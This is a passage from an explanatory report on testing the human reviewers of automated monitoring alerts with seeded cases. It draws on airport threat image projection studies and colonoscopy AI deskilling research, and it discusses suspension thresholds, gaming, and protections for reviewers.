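The test also needs true flags, or a reviewer who cancelled everything would get a perfect score. Adding 60 brings the total to 120 cases. Reviewing them at ten minutes each takes 20 hours a quarter, about 5% of the time the firm already spends on review.

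Making good test cases is harder than counting them. The firm can reuse old clips where other evidence settled what happened, or film volunteers at the wheel holding phones, vapes or sandwiches. A full review includes a call to the driver, so some volunteers must be available to take that call. Otherwise the exercise tests only how reviewers watch clips. The cases should also include subtle errors, like those that people mostly missed in the experiment with emissions figures, because a test full of obvious errors would make everyone look better at catching them than they are.

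A seeded flag must never lead to action against a real person. Even a cancelled gun alert can bring armed police to a school, and a fake sepsis alert could take a nurse away from a sick patient. Schools and hospitals should therefore run these tests as exercises, away from the live system.

Seeded flags also can't reveal errors of omission, in which staff miss a real event that the system failed to flag. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but a hospital that tested staff only on flagged patients could not detect this kind of decline.

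### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have used seeded cases for over twenty years. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine occasionally inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. A security officer who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the picture was a test. The Department for Transport's *Threat image projection (TIP) library software* lists the images approved for British aviation equipment.

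Threat image projection tests airport security officers by inserting images of prohibited items into X-ray images of bags. The best evidence that it works comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, in which Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million such tests of 728 officers at a European airport over four years. Officers who spotted more of the projected images also did better in covert tests, where people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. An earlier study had found this link in one set of data but not in another.

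Buser and colleagues also worked out how many images it takes to judge one officer. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. About 100 images gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the images were hard enough that officers missed more than a tenth of them. If a score has consequences for the individual, the researchers advise at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. The Spearman–Brown formula, which fitted their data, gives the extra images needed:

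times as many images = [target × (1 − current)] ÷ [current × (1 − target)]

A target reliability of 0.8 requires (0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 × 0.2), or 1.7, times as many images, which is about 170. A reliability of 0.9 requires about 390. The numbers for video clips would differ, but an employer that disciplined a reviewer based on 60 seeded flags would have weak evidence.

Some of the images are easy to recognise as tests. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers rated 600 of them and judged that 34% contained a visual flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Officers might learn to look for these flaws instead of weapons, and a reviewer might learn that test clips all come from the same lorry.

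Cabin baggage tests also usually record only whether the officer spotted the threat. An officer who stopped every bag would score 100%, while delaying passengers needlessly. A monitoring test that counted only how much real phone use reviewers confirmed would have the same fault, because a reviewer could score 100% by confirming every alert, including those against drivers who weren't using a phone. The machines in Buser's study had no automatic explosive detection, so the officers had no machine verdict to defer to. The airport tests therefore show that seeded cases can measure how well people do a job, but not that they cure automation bias.

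### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Reviewers who rely on a system may gradually get worse at judging cases without it. If they do, they will also be worse at noticing its mistakes, and the organisation will struggle to judge cases when the system breaks down.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for such a decline at four Polish clinics. In late 2021, the clinics introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

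Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it arrived, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients examined with the software off. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) and persisted after adjustment for age and sex. With the software on, the rate was 25.3%, which was not clearly different from the rate before it arrived. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed.

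There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the whole decline. The clinics did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they took more patients from the waiting list. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Venet Osmani suggests that the heavier workload may have tired the doctors. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits. The clinics with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which could partly be because those initial rates were high by chance. Budzyń and colleagues later described their study as a way to generate hypotheses.

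A later trial found no lasting loss in polyp detection. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. For less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. The only statistically significant change was the less experienced doctors' rise while using AI.

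Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. They also mention a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline. But the Norwegian trial could have missed a small loss. It planned for 688 colonoscopies per phase in each group to detect a change from 30% to 35%, and the formula used above for reviewers gives about 1,370 for the same change.

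The evidence therefore doesn't show that AI makes reviewers worse, but it is a good reason to check. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the same journal by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), recommends measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with the AI off. They point out that some loss of skill may be harmless, since doctors who no longer scan for every polyp can attend to other things. This is less reassuring for reviewers, whose job is to notice when the system is wrong.

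At the haulage firm, reviewers could spend a morning every three months judging clips with known answers, without seeing what the camera reported. The firm should run the same exercise before it installs the cameras, because it can't measure a decline without a starting point. It should pool results across reviewers, since even the Polish study had too few procedures to judge individual doctors. A hospital can use recorded cases, so that no patient loses the benefit of a useful alert. People hired after the system arrived may never have learned to judge cases without it, so the exercise also trains them.

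### Who runs the tests and who sees the results

The vendor, the manager who bought the system and the reviewers' own manager all benefit from good results, so none of them should choose the test cases. The European Union report recommends regular external audits that cover the reviewers as well as the technology. A small firm could exchange test clips with a similar firm or pay an outside expert whom the drivers' representatives also accept. Drivers should be able to suggest cases, because they know which objects the camera mistakes for phones.

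Everyone the system monitors should see a short summary of how many flags there were, how many true and false flags reviewers judged correctly in the tests, the margins of error, and what the firm changed as a result. Representatives also need the test method, results by type of error and group of drivers, and the clips once the tester has retired them. They don't need individual reviewers' scores or other drivers' files. According to the report, there are no standard measures of human oversight yet, so publishing the method matters as much as publishing the result.

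### Results that should suspend the system

As with a pilot, the firm and the representatives should agree on the limits before the first test. Suppose they decide that reviewers must cancel at least 75% of false flags. If reviewers cancel 36 of 60, the interval is 47% to 71%, which is entirely below the limit, so the firm should stop using flags for discipline at once. If they cancel 40, the interval is 54% to 77%, which includes the limit, so the firm should put any penalties on hold while it runs more tests.

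A stricter rule makes sense before the firm disciplines anybody, because reviewers' mistakes can harm drivers. The firm should have to show that the whole interval is above the limit. A reviewer who cancels 45 of 60 false flags would not pass, because the true rate could be as low as 63%. The firm could then test more cases or use the camera only to beep in the cab.

Some failures should be enough to suspend the system without any statistics. One is a cancelled flag that still leads to a penalty or a call to the police. Another is a clear gap between groups, for example if reviewers cancel far fewer false flags about older drivers than about others. A clear fall in unaided performance should lead to retraining first, and to suspension if it continues.

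Suspension can be partial. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a clinical lead who suspends an AI tool only for the conditions where it is failing, then informs the vendor. A hospital might keep a sepsis alert running with an extra check by a doctor, since turning it off could be more dangerous. Whatever it suspends, the organisation should reopen the decisions reviewers have made since they last passed a test.

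### Gaming and override quotas

Reviewers can learn to recognise test cases or warn each other about them. Managers can choose easy ones, and a firm can warn its reviewers when a test is coming. It helps to use fresh cases and an outside tester, and to check occasionally whether reviewers can spot the tests.

An override quota can do harm without making findings more accurate. Suppose the firm notices that its deferential reviewer overrides only 16% of flags and demands the careful reviewer's 64%. The easiest way to comply is to cancel more flags at random. That would leave 76 right findings and 205 wrong ones, so 27% of findings would be right, the same as before. The firm would blame fewer innocent drivers, but it would also let off 100 more drivers who had used a phone. A reviewer might instead fill the quota by cancelling flags about friends.

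A cap on overrides forces reviewers who reach it to confirm flags they believe are false. The firm should set targets only for reviewers' results on cases with known answers, and those targets should always cover both false and true flags.

### Testing reviewers is also monitoring

Reviewers may object that seeded tests subject them to the treatment the firm is supposed to be controlling, because someone secretly scores their work and could use the score against them. Some airports already reward or penalise officers for their scores on such tests.

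The objection is correct, so reviewers should have the same protections as drivers. They should know that tests take place, though not which cases are tests, and their representatives should help set the terms. They should see their own results and be able to dispute the answer marked as correct, since testers make mistakes too. A low score should lead to training and a check of the reviewer's workload, but should never be enough on its own to justify discipline.

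The firm still has good reason to test reviewers. A driver can lose their job because of a reviewer's decision, and drivers have no other way to find out whether anybody is really checking. Testing can also be much less intrusive than monitoring someone by camera all day, because it needs only the reviewer's answers to a few dozen cases. If the firm wants to record reviewers' screens or track their eyes as well, it should have to justify that separately.
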